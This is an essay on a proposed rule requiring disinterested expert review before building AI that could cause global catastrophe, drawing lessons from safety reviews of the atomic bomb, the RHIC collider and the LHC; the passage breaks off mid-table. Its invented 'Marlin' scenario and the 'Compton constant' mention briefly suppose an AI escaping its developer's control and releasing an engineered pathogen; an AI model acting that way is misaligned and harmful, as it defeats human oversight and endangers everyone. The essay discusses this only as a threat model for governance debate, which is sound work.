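# Independent expert review as a condition for building AI that could cause a global catastrophe

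## The proposed rule and the terms it depends on

Under the proposed rule, no one may build an AI system that could conceivably cause a global catastrophe unless disinterested experts have analysed the risk and judged it worth taking. A global catastrophe here means harm on the scale of civilisation, including human extinction.

The rule responds to the worry that a very capable AI system might escape human control or give someone the means to kill on a vast scale. In 2023 many leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025). For now the decision to build such a system rests mostly with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems. Physicists faced a similar decision earlier, first over the atomic bomb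 and later over particle colliders, and the basic ideas are easiest to see in those cases.

### Four elements and an invented project

Under the proposed rule, nobody may build an AI system that has a conceivable chance of causing a global catastrophe unless a group of disinterested experts has judged the risk worth taking. The trigger, the judges, the test and the ban are all less precise than they sound.

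Suppose a frontier developer wants to train a model, Marlin, that would run drug-discovery laboratories with little supervision. Nobody has shown that Marlin could do anything terrible. A few researchers have published a scenario in which a model with its skills slips out of the company's control and releases an engineered pathogen, and nobody has managed to refute it. The company's own safety team puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone at 1 in 100,000. Two university groups look at the same tests of Marlin's smaller predecessor and say 1 in 1,000. The company expects Marlin's drugs to save a million lives. (The project and all of its figures are fictional.)

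On a strict reading of the trigger, "conceivable" covers any scenario that specialists cannot rule out, so Marlin needs a review. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for an international duty to regulate AI, leans towards this reading, holding that the risk deserves very serious attention even while its exact nature is unclear. A loose reading requires some positive sign of danger, such as an alarming skill in the predecessor's test results. The predecessor showed none, so the company goes ahead and the other three elements never apply. But the strict reading could require a review for every chatbot, because a determined pessimist can conceive of a catastrophe from almost anything, and the review would then soon become a formality.

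The estimated risk from Marlin depends on who counts as a disinterested reviewer, even though the evidence is the same. A disinterested reviewer neither gains nor loses by the verdict. If that excludes everyone with a salary, shares, a grant or job prospects at the company or its rivals, perhaps only the university groups remain, and the estimate is 1 in 1,000. If reviewers need only work in a separate department of the company, or for a consultancy it pays, the estimate is 1 in 100,000.

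Multiplying the probability by the 8 billion people alive gives the expected deaths, which are 80,000 on the company's figure and 8 million on the universities'. A cost-benefit analysis compares expected gains and losses on a common scale. Marlin passes on the company's figure, because the million lives it would save outweigh the 80,000 lost, but fails on the universities'. A risk threshold is a level of risk, fixed in advance, above which a project may not proceed, whatever its benefits. If the threshold had been set at 1 in 10 million, Marlin would fail on either figure.

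A strict reading of the rule makes the reviewers' verdict binding, so training never starts if the verdict is bad, while a loose reading lets the company proceed after the reviewers publish their advice. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) takes the strict approach. It recommends that a single centralised project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, have a civilian-led board whose technical experts are full members and whose recommendations are binding. The board would assess safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The proposal also bars members of any one political party from holding more than three seats, and warns against treating a record of machine-learning publications as a qualification for judging the risks of frontier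 models.

The rule also depends on who bears the burden of proof, which is the duty to make the case. This decides what happens when the reviewers cannot tell whether Marlin is safe enough. The company can then train it if critics have to show that it is too dangerous, but not if the company has to show that it is safe enough. The word "unless" in the rule puts the burden on the builder, and so does any scheme that starts from a safety case. Because people can prove so little about a system that does not exist yet, who bears the burden may matter more than where the threshold is set.

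### Before training or before release

For AI, "built" could refer to training, the long and expensive computation that produces a model, or to the model's later release to customers. The rule requires prior review to end with a favourable result before training starts. Much of what people propose under similar names would happen later. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AGI laboratories, universities and civil society. Of the 51 who replied, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that the laboratories should carry out risk assessments before deployment and should have third parties audit their models. However, 41 experts did not answer, and an expert can favour an audit of a finished model while rejecting an outside veto on training one.

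A review before training, unlike one before release, covers harm that a model might do while its developer is still testing it or using it internally, or after a thief has copied it. A refusal before training also costs the company far less, because it has not yet paid to build the model. But the reviewers have no finished model to test, so they must extrapolate from plans, safeguards and the behaviour of smaller models.

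In the older cases from physics, the danger could begin only when someone detonated the bomb or switched on the collider, so a review could wait until the machine was built and still come before the danger. With an AI system, the danger may begin as soon as the system runs, which it already does during training.

### Estimates, bounds and expected deaths

A risk estimate is a judgement of how probable a harm is. A risk bound is an upper limit on that probability, derived from some argument; the true probability may be far lower. The two are easy to confuse, and Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, criticized physicists who had drawn too much comfort from a bound.

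Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei one after another until it had consumed the Earth. Cosmic rays produce similar collisions in nature, and one group of physicists, Dar and colleagues, reasoned that if such collisions made killer strangelets, they would be destroying stars more often than astronomers observe. The group used the observed rate of supernovae to calculate that the chance of ten years of running the collider rapidly destroying the Earth was less than 2 in 100 million.

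That number is an upper bound on the risk. As Kent points out, the argument is compatible with a true risk of zero, and if current physical theory is right, the risk is zero. But someone who has only the bound cannot assume that. He advises asking whether one would still proceed if the risk equaled the bound. If not, the bound alone is not reassuring, and the case for safety has to rest on something else, such as confidence in the theory.

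To decide whether a bound is low enough, Kent turns to expected deaths, the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill:

$$E_d = p \times N$$

With 8 billion people, a 1% risk of killing everyone gives 80 million expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 10 million gives 800. Kent's calculation for the collider used a population of 6 billion, so the ceiling of 2 in 100 million came to 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that the collider would never have won political approval if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd", which is understandable because by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. Kent's answer is that people who buy insurance already reason this way. They treat a small chance of a huge loss as at least as bad as losing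 the average amount for certain, and usually worse, so expected deaths if anything understate how bad the gamble is. The reasoning holds up, but the estimate of expected deaths is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it.

Kent also separates negligible risk, which is so small that it needs no justification, from acceptable risk, which is larger but which someone judges worth taking for the benefits. He counts a risk as negligible only if expected deaths are well below one. With today's population, that means a probability of killing everyone far below 1 in 8 billion. A larger risk can still be acceptable, but defending it means pointing to benefits and giving up the claim that the risk is negligible. Kent complains that Brookhaven's defenders claimed only that the risk was negligible.

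In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2016) identifies a double standard. He notes that American regulators often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Yet the report that Brookhaven commissioned described "a comfortable margin of error" in a calculation that capped the risk to the whole Earth at 1 in 10,000, later revised down to 1 in 100,000. Johnson equates a 1-in-10,000 risk to everyone with more than 700,000 certain deaths. The 1-in-10,000 figure is an upper bound based on one of the more cautious sets of assumptions, and nobody involved believed the true risk was anywhere near it.

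### The atmospheric ignition study

The earliest known case of scientists seriously asking whether their own work might end the world dates from 1942. Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, described it in a 1991 interview. Horgan published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Perhaps eight physicists were meeting at Berkeley when Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

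Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the head of Los Alamos, took the train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) says the two men met at Compton's lake house in Michigan and concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not ignite. (*The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, dates the trip to July 1943, which does not fit Bethe's account.) Meanwhile, Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller then asked Emil Konopinski to analyze the problem more fully.

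The full written analysis, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, examines whether a heated region of air could gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, which is necessary for burning to spread. A collision between two nitrogen nuclei can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, and the total gain depends on how often colliding nuclei fuse. Nobody had measured that, so the three men based their figure on the geometric size of the nucleus, a generous assumption. The air loses energy when electrons in the hot gas give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The analysis calls the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". It shrank as the temperature rose, but losses always exceeded gains.

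Wiescher and Langanke date this report to 1946, the year after the first atomic test, code-named Trinity. Bethe remembered the question as settled before Trinity, and the theorists may well have had the essential argument by then, but they lacked data on the fusion rates. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured those rates only in the early 1950s, without being told why anyone wanted them, and found that the rate for nitrogen was lower than the report had assumed.

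None of this yields a numerical probability. The report ends with a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and a call for more work. A number became attached to the story in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday supplement. In her account, Compton had decided to halt work on the bomb if the chance of global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and the calculated figure came out slightly lower. At today's population, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is 24,000 expected deaths.

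Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced such a figure, and in 2000 he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". In the 1970s, Bethe had instead said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because he seems never to have corrected Buck. Compton may not have set the limit, but it is fairly certain that no calculation produced the number.

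The figure varies between sources. Horgan gives it as one in three million, while *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives three in 100,000, about ninety times as high. The paper calls the story apocryphal but still proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that powerful AI escapes human control.

Bethe seems to have grown more confident over the years. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee, as Time reported, that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". Bethe (1946), writing for the public, called the concern "very well taken". He later said, in a remark quoted by Nautilus, that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

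Of the four elements, the project did well on the trigger, because its scientists took a conceivable catastrophe seriously and studied it. It did less well on the judge, because the people who did the analysis were also building the bomb, and if Buck's account is right, one of their leaders set the limit. They were also under time pressure. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of Trinity, notes that President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and that postponing the test would have sent him into the talks without knowing whether the United States had a working weapon.

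Still, the insiders got the physics right, so the case is poor evidence that insiders misjudge risks. It is also hard to say who else could have checked the physics in a secret wartime project. But if the insiders had misjudged the risk, an outsider would have had no way to tell. Johnson finds much the same arrangement in American law seventy years later, where government agencies decide for themselves whether the risks of their own experiments are acceptable.

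### Early versions of the rule for AI

No one person seems to have originated the rule for AI. Kent came close to a general version in 2003, when he called for agreed limits and for early debate involving experts with no stake in the experiment, but he was writing about physics. *Unethical Research* (2016) describes an early version for AI, proposed by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Before any building started, a board of AI experts would examine each research proposal and decide whether it concerned ordinary AI or might lead to full AGI. But the board would sort proposals without weighing risks against benefits, and the account includes no requirement that its members be disinterested.

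*The threat of AI is real*, a 2023 Science Focus article by a writer who had testified to the US Senate that May, proposed an approval system modelled on the one for medicines. A company would have to convince regulators, ideally independent scientists, that its product was safe and that its benefits were worth the risk. The rule describes the reviewers and their test in almost the same words, but the article's approval system covers large-scale deployment, so a company could train whatever it liked. In 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposed a board with binding authority, but it was meant for one centralised project, whereas the rule would cover every developer.

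People who agree that someone should check dangerous AI projects disagree about who should do it. Some want experts with no stake in the outcome to review projects in advance. Others would have a public body decide by weighing costs against benefits, or let the developers decide under outside scrutiny. There are also two lines of argument against giving experts the decision at all. The disagreement depends on four questions: who counts as disinterested, whether experts can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, how large a risk could be worth taking, and who would have the power to stop a project.

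## The case for advance review by experts with no stake

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, argued for this kind of review in a dispute over a particle collider, though he did not claim the collider was dangerous. He objected to the procedure, in which the laboratory's managers chose some physicists to consult, those physicists applied their own sense of how much risk was tolerable, and their reassurances went out to the public. Kent wanted society to agree in advance on limits for acceptable risk, and scientists to find out well before any risky experiment whether it would stay within them. He also wanted the debate to include experts with no stake in the experiment.

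If a risk limit is agreed in advance, outsiders can check whether the calculated risk falls below it. Without one, a physicist can calculate a risk and just call it small, and Kent warned that people may reasonably take that for public relations. Starting the review early also leaves time to address doubts. Kent thought more theoretical work, and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the collider's risk a great deal. He thought the physicists had misread their own numbers, which people trained in risk analysis might have noticed, but he did not accuse them of dishonesty.

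The proposed rule has experts judge whether a risk is worth taking. Kent would give them the smaller job of establishing how large the risk could be. He thinks policy on how much risk to accept should follow the majority view, and he doubts that everyone would ever agree on one number.

### The strangelet scare

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven collides gold nuclei head-on at close to the speed of light. In July 1999, as the laboratory prepared to start it up, *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who feared that it might create black holes, along with a reply by Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics. Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case* that Wilczek dismissed the fear of black holes and then added, apparently as an afterthought, that the collider might produce strangelets, which he called "a speculative but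 quite respectable possibility". He also said that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", but his remark had given reporters a story.

Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. Strange matter, which nobody has observed, would also contain many strange quarks, which are heavier. In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that it might still be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. A positively charged strangelet would repel the nuclei around it and do no harm, but a negatively charged one would attract a nucleus, absorb part of it and grow. This would briefly make the strangelet positive, but it would pick up electrons until it was negative again and then attract another nucleus.

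Later that month, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists for a report: Wilczek, Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. All four had research funding from the US Department of Energy, which also owns Brookhaven. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), quotes Marburger's request "to reduce to a single comprehensive report the arguments" on the safety of each scenario. That reads more like a request for a summary than for an investigation, although the panel did make new calculations. The panel finished in about two months and saw no reason to delay the collider.

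Three theorists at CERN, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, wrote a second review at about the same time and also found the collider safe. In his later article on government agencies, Johnson observes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, so its theorists had some reason to find fault. But they also had some reason to find the collider safe, because CERN was planning its own heavy-ion collisions at much higher energies, and a strangelet scare could have spread to those.

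### The Moon and the supernovae

Both reviews drew their bounds from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei. Cosmic rays have been colliding with other matter for billions of years without any sign of a killer strangelet.

Busza and colleagues began with the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it and plenty of iron in its soil. They estimated that iron nuclei from space have struck iron on the lunar surface about 10²⁸ times in 5 billion years. RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If RHIC were going to make just one killer strangelet in that time, collisions on the Moon should already have made about 5 × 10¹⁶.

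Most strangelets created by cosmic rays would have broken up harmlessly. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so whatever they produce can end up almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so a new strangelet would keep moving and have to pass through rock before it stopped. The panel considered several survival rates and used the lowest, one strangelet in 10 million. It also considered collisions that are more like RHIC's but rarer, because cosmic rays contain much less gold than iron and high energies are less common than low ones.

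| Collisions on the Moon | Surviving strangelets on the Moon for each one made at RHIC | Implied bound on RHIC's risk, first version | Bound, revised version | Expected deaths at the revised bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 5 billion | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
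| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 0.1 | none | none | no limit |

The strangelet counts appear in the first version of the panel's report, and Kent calculated the bounds beside them. The expected deaths assume the 6 billion people then alive. The bottom row is closest to what RHIC does, and in that case the Moon's survival offers no reassurance. The panel put most weight on the top row because it thought strangelets would form more easily at lower energies and iron was a reasonable substitute for gold.

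Dar and his colleagues made a harsher assumption. Suppose that every strangelet forms at rest relative to the collision. Then all of those on the Moon would be moving fast and would break up, while all of those at RHIC would survive, and the whole lunar argument fails. So the three theorists turned to deep space, where two cosmic rays sometimes meet nearly head-on and could leave a strangelet drifting. The gas that collapses into a typical star comes from a volume of about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, and it would sweep up any strangelets inside. The star would later blow up in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so at most one collision in 10¹⁹ can produce a killer strangelet. Multiplying by the number of collisions planned at RHIC gives the bound of 2 in 100 million:

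$$10^{-19} \times (2 \times 10^{11}) = 2 \times 10^{-8}$$

Anyone reviewing an AI system lacks this kind of evidence, because large models do not occur in nature and so there is no 5-billion-year record of them to examine.

### "A comfortable margin of error"

Kent calculates that the weakest of the revised lunar bounds allows 60,000 expected deaths, while the supernova bound allows 120. In their first version, Busza and colleagues described the second and third rows of the table as a "comfortable margin of error", which Johnson criticised.

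In a note added in 2015, Kent offered a guess at how four able physicists could have written this. If RHIC were certain to make a killer strangelet, the Moon would have had about 10,000, and its chance of surviving them all would be absurdly small. That looks enormously reassuring, but it only rules out near-certain disaster. Let $q$ be the number of killer strangelets that RHIC should produce on average. Then

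$$P(\text{Moon survives}) = e^{-10{,}000\,q}$$

For $q = 1$, the Moon's chance of surviving is effectively zero. For $q = 1/10{,}000$, it is $e^{-1}$, or about 37%, so the Moon's survival is hardly evidence against a 1-in-10,000 risk to the Earth.

Dar and his colleagues made a similar slip when they concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Ten years divided by 2 in 100 million is 500 million years, but that is the running time at which their bound on the risk reaches 100%. Kent pointed out to them in January 2000 that the calculation would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point during that time.

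Kent concedes that most people aren't troubled by a personal risk of 2 in 100 million, which is about an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. He used British rules on nuclear waste to derive his own proposed limit for a risk to everyone, which is far below one in a million billion per year.

After Kent's criticism, the panel revised its paper, replacing the reassuring phrases with a disclaimer: "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". Kent found the revision scientifically adequate. However, he understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and the widely publicised reassurances also relied heavily on it. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought a new authorisation, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the unrevised text. An agreed limit would have made the difference between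 the two versions much harder to miss.

Some people told Kent that limits as strict as his would halt much of human activity. He replied that nobody had shown which activities would have to stop, and that he would reconsider if someone did. He accepted that some interesting experiments would start late or never happen.

### The argument from theory

The panel replied that it did not need the bounds, because theory alone ruled out a disaster. RHIC could destroy the Earth only if strange matter were stable in bulk, very small lumps of it could last, a collision could make one, and that lump were most stable with a negative charge. The panel thought each of these unlikely. Searches had found no stable strange matter. Surface effects should make small lumps less stable than large ones, as they do with nuclei. Because strange quarks are heavier than the other two kinds, strange matter should contain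 somewhat fewer of them, which leaves it with a positive charge.

Producing a strangelet may be the least plausible step in the disaster scenario. A strangelet would be a cold object, and the collisions are at least ten times too hot for one to form. From the rate at which lower-energy collisions assemble light nuclei, the panel estimated that about 10⁴³ collisions would be needed to produce one typical strangelet. At that rate, RHIC's ten-year programme had a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹ of making even one. That estimate was for a harmless, positively charged strangelet; a negative one would need more strange quarks and so would be even harder to make. In nearly all the models, strangelets also become rarer as the energy rises, so the older machines at Brookhaven and CERN should have been more likely to make them, but experimenters there had looked and found none.

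Kent allowed that relying on theory alone might be defensible, but said the panel had originally made and publicised a different argument. This is a little unfair. In the first version, the panel already stated that theory alone would exclude any problem, though it also said that it tried to avoid relying on theory alone wherever it could, and the cosmic-ray evidence was prominent in the public reassurances. Kent quotes two physicists, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who defended RHIC's safety in *Nature* but wanted something firmer than theory: "The word 'unlikely', however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough".

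Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, observes that scientists routinely drop an idea with a 1% chance of being right, and that research would be very slow if they did not. But when an experiment might end the world, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is too large to ignore. The panel never stated its own chance of error. Wilczek had called strangelets at RHIC a respectable possibility only months before signing the panel's report, which found them extremely unlikely, though he presumably had the harmless kind in mind. However, a mistake in one of the arguments would not by itself cause a catastrophe, since the remaining conditions would still have to hold.

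Kent never disputed the theoretical arguments, which seem to be much the strongest part of the case for RHIC. But they are a problem for his own scheme. If society had agreed on a limit of, say, one in a trillion, the panel could not have shown that RHIC met it, because its most convincing arguments gave no overall probability.

### One team for safety and one against

The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero was unhappy with the RHIC reviews for a different reason. He had been Secretary General of Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that campaigns against nuclear weapons, and had accepted the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize on its behalf. In a 2000 article, which Johnson quotes, he wrote that the reports sometimes seemed to him "biased towards allaying fears". Many colleagues he had spoken to privately about the matter, including friends, seemed to him more concerned with public relations than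 with complete objectivity, though he said he understood their motives.

The remedy associated with Calogero is to appoint two teams. One makes the case for safety, and the other tries to refute it by looking for hidden assumptions and ways things could go wrong. Kent, who described the method that same year, said he gathered that analysts often used it for large disasters. The method does not require unbiased people. The second team's members succeed by finding a flaw, so their bias runs against the first team's.

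Kent wrote his 2000 paper as a volunteer for the second team. He pointed out that the lunar bounds fail if gold makes strangelets much more readily than iron does, regardless of how the strangelets move afterwards. The supernova bound had other gaps. A strangelet that lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years might have time to start consuming the Earth, but in space it would decay before any star could sweep it up. Strangelets might become harmless when they met hydrogen, which is most of what they would meet in space, but grow when they met heavier nuclei. Or they might speed up each time they absorbed a nucleus, then break apart in a later collision. Kent also warned that even the harmless, positively charged kind could be dangerous inside the Sun, where gravity would push nuclei into it despite the repulsion, so laboratories ought to be careful about reusing old detector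 parts in spacecraft.

Some of this changed the panel's mind. In their revised version, Busza and colleagues accepted that short-lived strangelets would undermine the supernova argument and that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger. They thanked Kent for correspondence on the point, and also thanked Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had started the affair.

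The panel was also irritated, and complained that these worst cases rested on arguments that "bend, if not break, the laws of physics". This objection to the method is fair, because a team assigned to find loopholes can always find another, and someone still has to decide which matter. Even so, two critics whom nobody had appointed got a panel of eminent physicists to withdraw part of its case. They might have achieved more if Brookhaven had appointed them at the start; Kent's paper is dated a year after the panel reported.

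### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The 1999 panel dismissed Wagner's black hole scenario in a few lines. It estimated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be too weak to make a black hole by a factor of about 10²², and called a machine that came anywhere near doing so "a pipe dream". Calogero, though suspicious of the strangelet reports, agreed that simple calculations settled the black hole question.

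Everyone had assumed that space has three dimensions. In 2001 Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, suggested that if space has extra hidden dimensions, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was then building near Geneva, might produce a black hole every second. Two other physicists made similar predictions. Calogero had been one of the reviewers' sharpest critics and had still missed this possibility, so a second team drawn from the same generation of physicists might well have missed it too. The time before the LHC was due to start helped, because somebody happened to develop the theory during it.

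According to Johnson, whose account is unfriendly to CERN, the lab's director-general then asked six scientists to review the LHC's safety. CERN called the panel independent, although one of the six worked there. In 2003 the panel reported that under the new theory the LHC would make black holes, but that they would vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes give off radiation and so lose mass, and that the smallest are the hottest and vanish fastest. The panel concluded that there was no "conceivable risk".

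The 2003 panel rested its case on black holes evaporating through Hawking radiation. Most physicists accept Hawking's result, but nobody has observed the radiation. In 2003 the mathematician Adam Helfer wrote that its derivation rests on "dubious assumptions". A year later William Unruh, who had done much to establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes radiate "remains an open question". Unruh later told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be very weird for them not to.

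In 2007 CERN set up a second group, made up of five physicists from its own theory division, and nobody presented it as independent. One member, Michelangelo Mangano, worked with Giddings on the case that the 2003 panel had set aside, a black hole that does not evaporate. It would start out so much smaller than an atom that it would pass through rock almost without touching anything, and it could grow only by hitting particles directly. Giddings and Mangano calculated how long it would need to consume the Earth. In a universe with seven dimensions, including time, it would need at least 6 billion years, by which point the Sun will probably have engulfed the planet. With five dimensions, the minimum was 300,000 years, which was too short to be reassuring.

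Giddings and Mangano therefore went back to cosmic rays, and met the same difficulty that Dar and his colleagues had found with the Moon. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it could pass straight through the Earth, while one made by two head-on beams might stay. The Earth's survival was therefore not enough to show that the LHC was safe, and they needed to look at something dense enough to stop a fast black hole. Neutron stars are, but their magnetic fields could slow the incoming cosmic rays too much for a fair comparison with the LHC. White dwarfs, the compact remains of ordinary stars, sometimes have weaker fields. Giddings and Mangano identified eight with a suitable mass, field and age. All eight still exist, and they concluded that the LHC's black holes posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

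The CERN group adopted this argument in its 2008 report, which several bodies then checked. The main one was CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a group of about 20 outside scientists who advise the laboratory on its research. Five people, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, wrote the committee's assessment, and the committee endorsed the report's conclusions. The leaders of the American Physical Society's particle physics division also endorsed them. The *Journal of Physics G* later published the report after peer review.

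Johnson sees a pattern of retreat in which physicists presented each argument as beyond doubt, quietly dropped it when it weakened, and presented the next with the same confidence. He also says the 2008 group overstated its case. It wrote that nature had already run the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth and that "the planet still exists", although Giddings and Mangano had admitted that the Earth might not trap such black holes. But the white-dwarf argument is better than the one it replaced, because it holds even if Hawking was wrong. If he was right, the LHC is safe for two reasons. Physicists are supposed to improve their arguments when critics find holes in them, and the conclusion survived each time, but the false confidence at each stage is harder to excuse.

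CERN did not appoint an opposing team. The closest equivalent was Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist at the University of Tübingen, who calculated that a black hole from the LHC might consume the Earth in a little over five years. CERN's scientists never formally answered his papers. The laboratory asked Hermann Nicolai, of a Max Planck institute in Germany, to comment, and he judged the argument invalid and inconsistent. CERN put his comments on a website about its environmental record. Opponents also failed to stop the machine in court.

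Kent had asked for experts with no stake. The 2003 panel came closer to this than the one at Brookhaven, since five of its six members worked elsewhere, but CERN's director-general had picked them. The 2008 group fell far short, and the outside committee that checked its work was CERN's own advisory body. Giddings was not at CERN when he did the research, but CERN had already granted him a visiting post, which he took up later. It would have been hard to find experts with much less of a stake. Kent himself acknowledged financial support from CERN in his 2003 paper. Nearly 9,000 physicists worldwide were officially involved in CERN's experiments, and physicists throughout the field remembered 1993, when Congress cancelled a larger American collider after spending $2 billion on it.

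The LHC's safety review was better timed than RHIC's. The 2003 review came five years before the machine first ran, though more than a decade after CERN had decided to build it. But the argument that CERN finally relied on was not available until 2008, the year the LHC started up. If the evidence from white dwarfs had not settled the question, CERN would have had very little time to find another argument, and the machine was already built, at a cost that Johnson puts at $10 billion or more.

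No one seems to have set an acceptable level of risk beforehand, either. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", and Johnson asks what level of risk they would have considered significant.

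## The case for a public body that weighs costs against benefits

The American judge Richard Posner worried about the same collider as Kent, but he wanted someone to put a price on its benefits and compare them with the danger rather than set a fixed limit on risk. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, he argued that government should do this.

Posner sat on a federal appeals court and was a leading figure in law and economics, a school that judges legal rules by whether their benefits exceed their costs. His book concentrates on asteroids, collider accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. He also considered superintelligent machines that might kill or enslave people. According to *The Big One* (Parson 2007), he set them aside because he thought they were decades of research away.

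### Why Posner would not leave it to scientists

Posner objected that Brookhaven had picked its own assessors, all four of whose careers would benefit if RHIC succeeded. *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone 2005) lists the rewards Posner had in mind as prestige, better jobs and personal satisfaction.

*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) contains a physicist's reply. As far as Kapusta knew, the panel's two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration, and its two theorists had never written a paper together before. He adds that physicists relish attacking each other's work. This shows that the four were independent of one another, but it doesn't answer Posner's complaint that they all had a stake in the collider. Kapusta had a stake in such machines too, because he had recently joined an experiment at the LHC.

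Kapusta's history of an earlier scare may be a better argument for a standing body than anything in Posner's complaint. In the mid-1970s, physicists at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California began colliding nuclei in the Bevalac. Some wondered whether the collisions might create a dense form of nuclear matter that would swallow the Earth. A committee of seven met for a day and a half in January 1978, some years after the first experiments. Its members included the laboratory's associate director for nuclear science and one of the two theorists best known for proposing the dense matter. They agreed unanimously that the danger called for no special precautions, partly because cosmic rays had not destroyed the Moon. Their report filled one page, and few physicists saw it. When Kapusta later asked the laboratory for a copy, the director's office could not find one. By then, Brookhaven's panel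 had repeated much of the committee's work.

Posner's further reason was that someone has to compare the risk with the benefits, and physicists, even those with no stake, are not trained to do that. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of the book, he says that society cannot leave the necessary measures to scientists, and that law and the social sciences are crucial too. He also distrusted untrained intuition, because he thought people tend to overrate the benefits of science, underrate its dangers, and ignore very small probabilities. He intended cost-benefit analysis to correct for all of this.

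### The calculation for RHIC

Stone reproduces Posner's figures for the RHIC collider, which cost $600 million to build and about $130 million a year to run. Posner expected it to run for ten years and put its benefits at $250 million a year. Past accelerators had led to medical scanners and better ways of making computer chips, although he admitted that this one was unlikely to yield anything of commercial value soon. He discounted future sums by 3% a year, so the running costs had a present value of $1.1 billion and the benefits $2.1 billion. If the collider carried no risk, its benefits would exceed its total costs by $400 million.

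Posner then put a price on human extinction. Economists usually infer the value of a life from the payment people demand for taking small risks. Someone who wants $7,000 to accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of death implicitly values their life at $7 million, which is close to the average in American studies. Posner argued that people care much less about extremely small risks, and for those he cut the value to $50,000. The world then had 6 billion people, which he doubled to 12 billion as a crude allowance for future generations. At $50,000 each, the cost of extinction came to $600 trillion.

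For the sake of argument, he assumed that RHIC had a 1-in-10-million chance each year of destroying the Earth:

$$10^{-7} \times 12\ \text{billion} \times \$50{,}000 = \$60\ \text{million a year}$$

Over ten years, after discounting, this comes to about $500 million. That brings the collider's total cost to $2.2 billion, which is $100 million more than its benefits. Posner concluded that RHIC should close, at least temporarily.

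### Whether the calculation holds up

The shortfall is less than 5% of the benefits, and most of the inputs are guesses. Parson suggests several changes that seem as reasonable as Posner's own choices. The table shows their effects and the effect of leaving out the construction cost.

| Change to Posner's figures | Expected cost of extinction | Benefits minus all costs |
|---|---|---|
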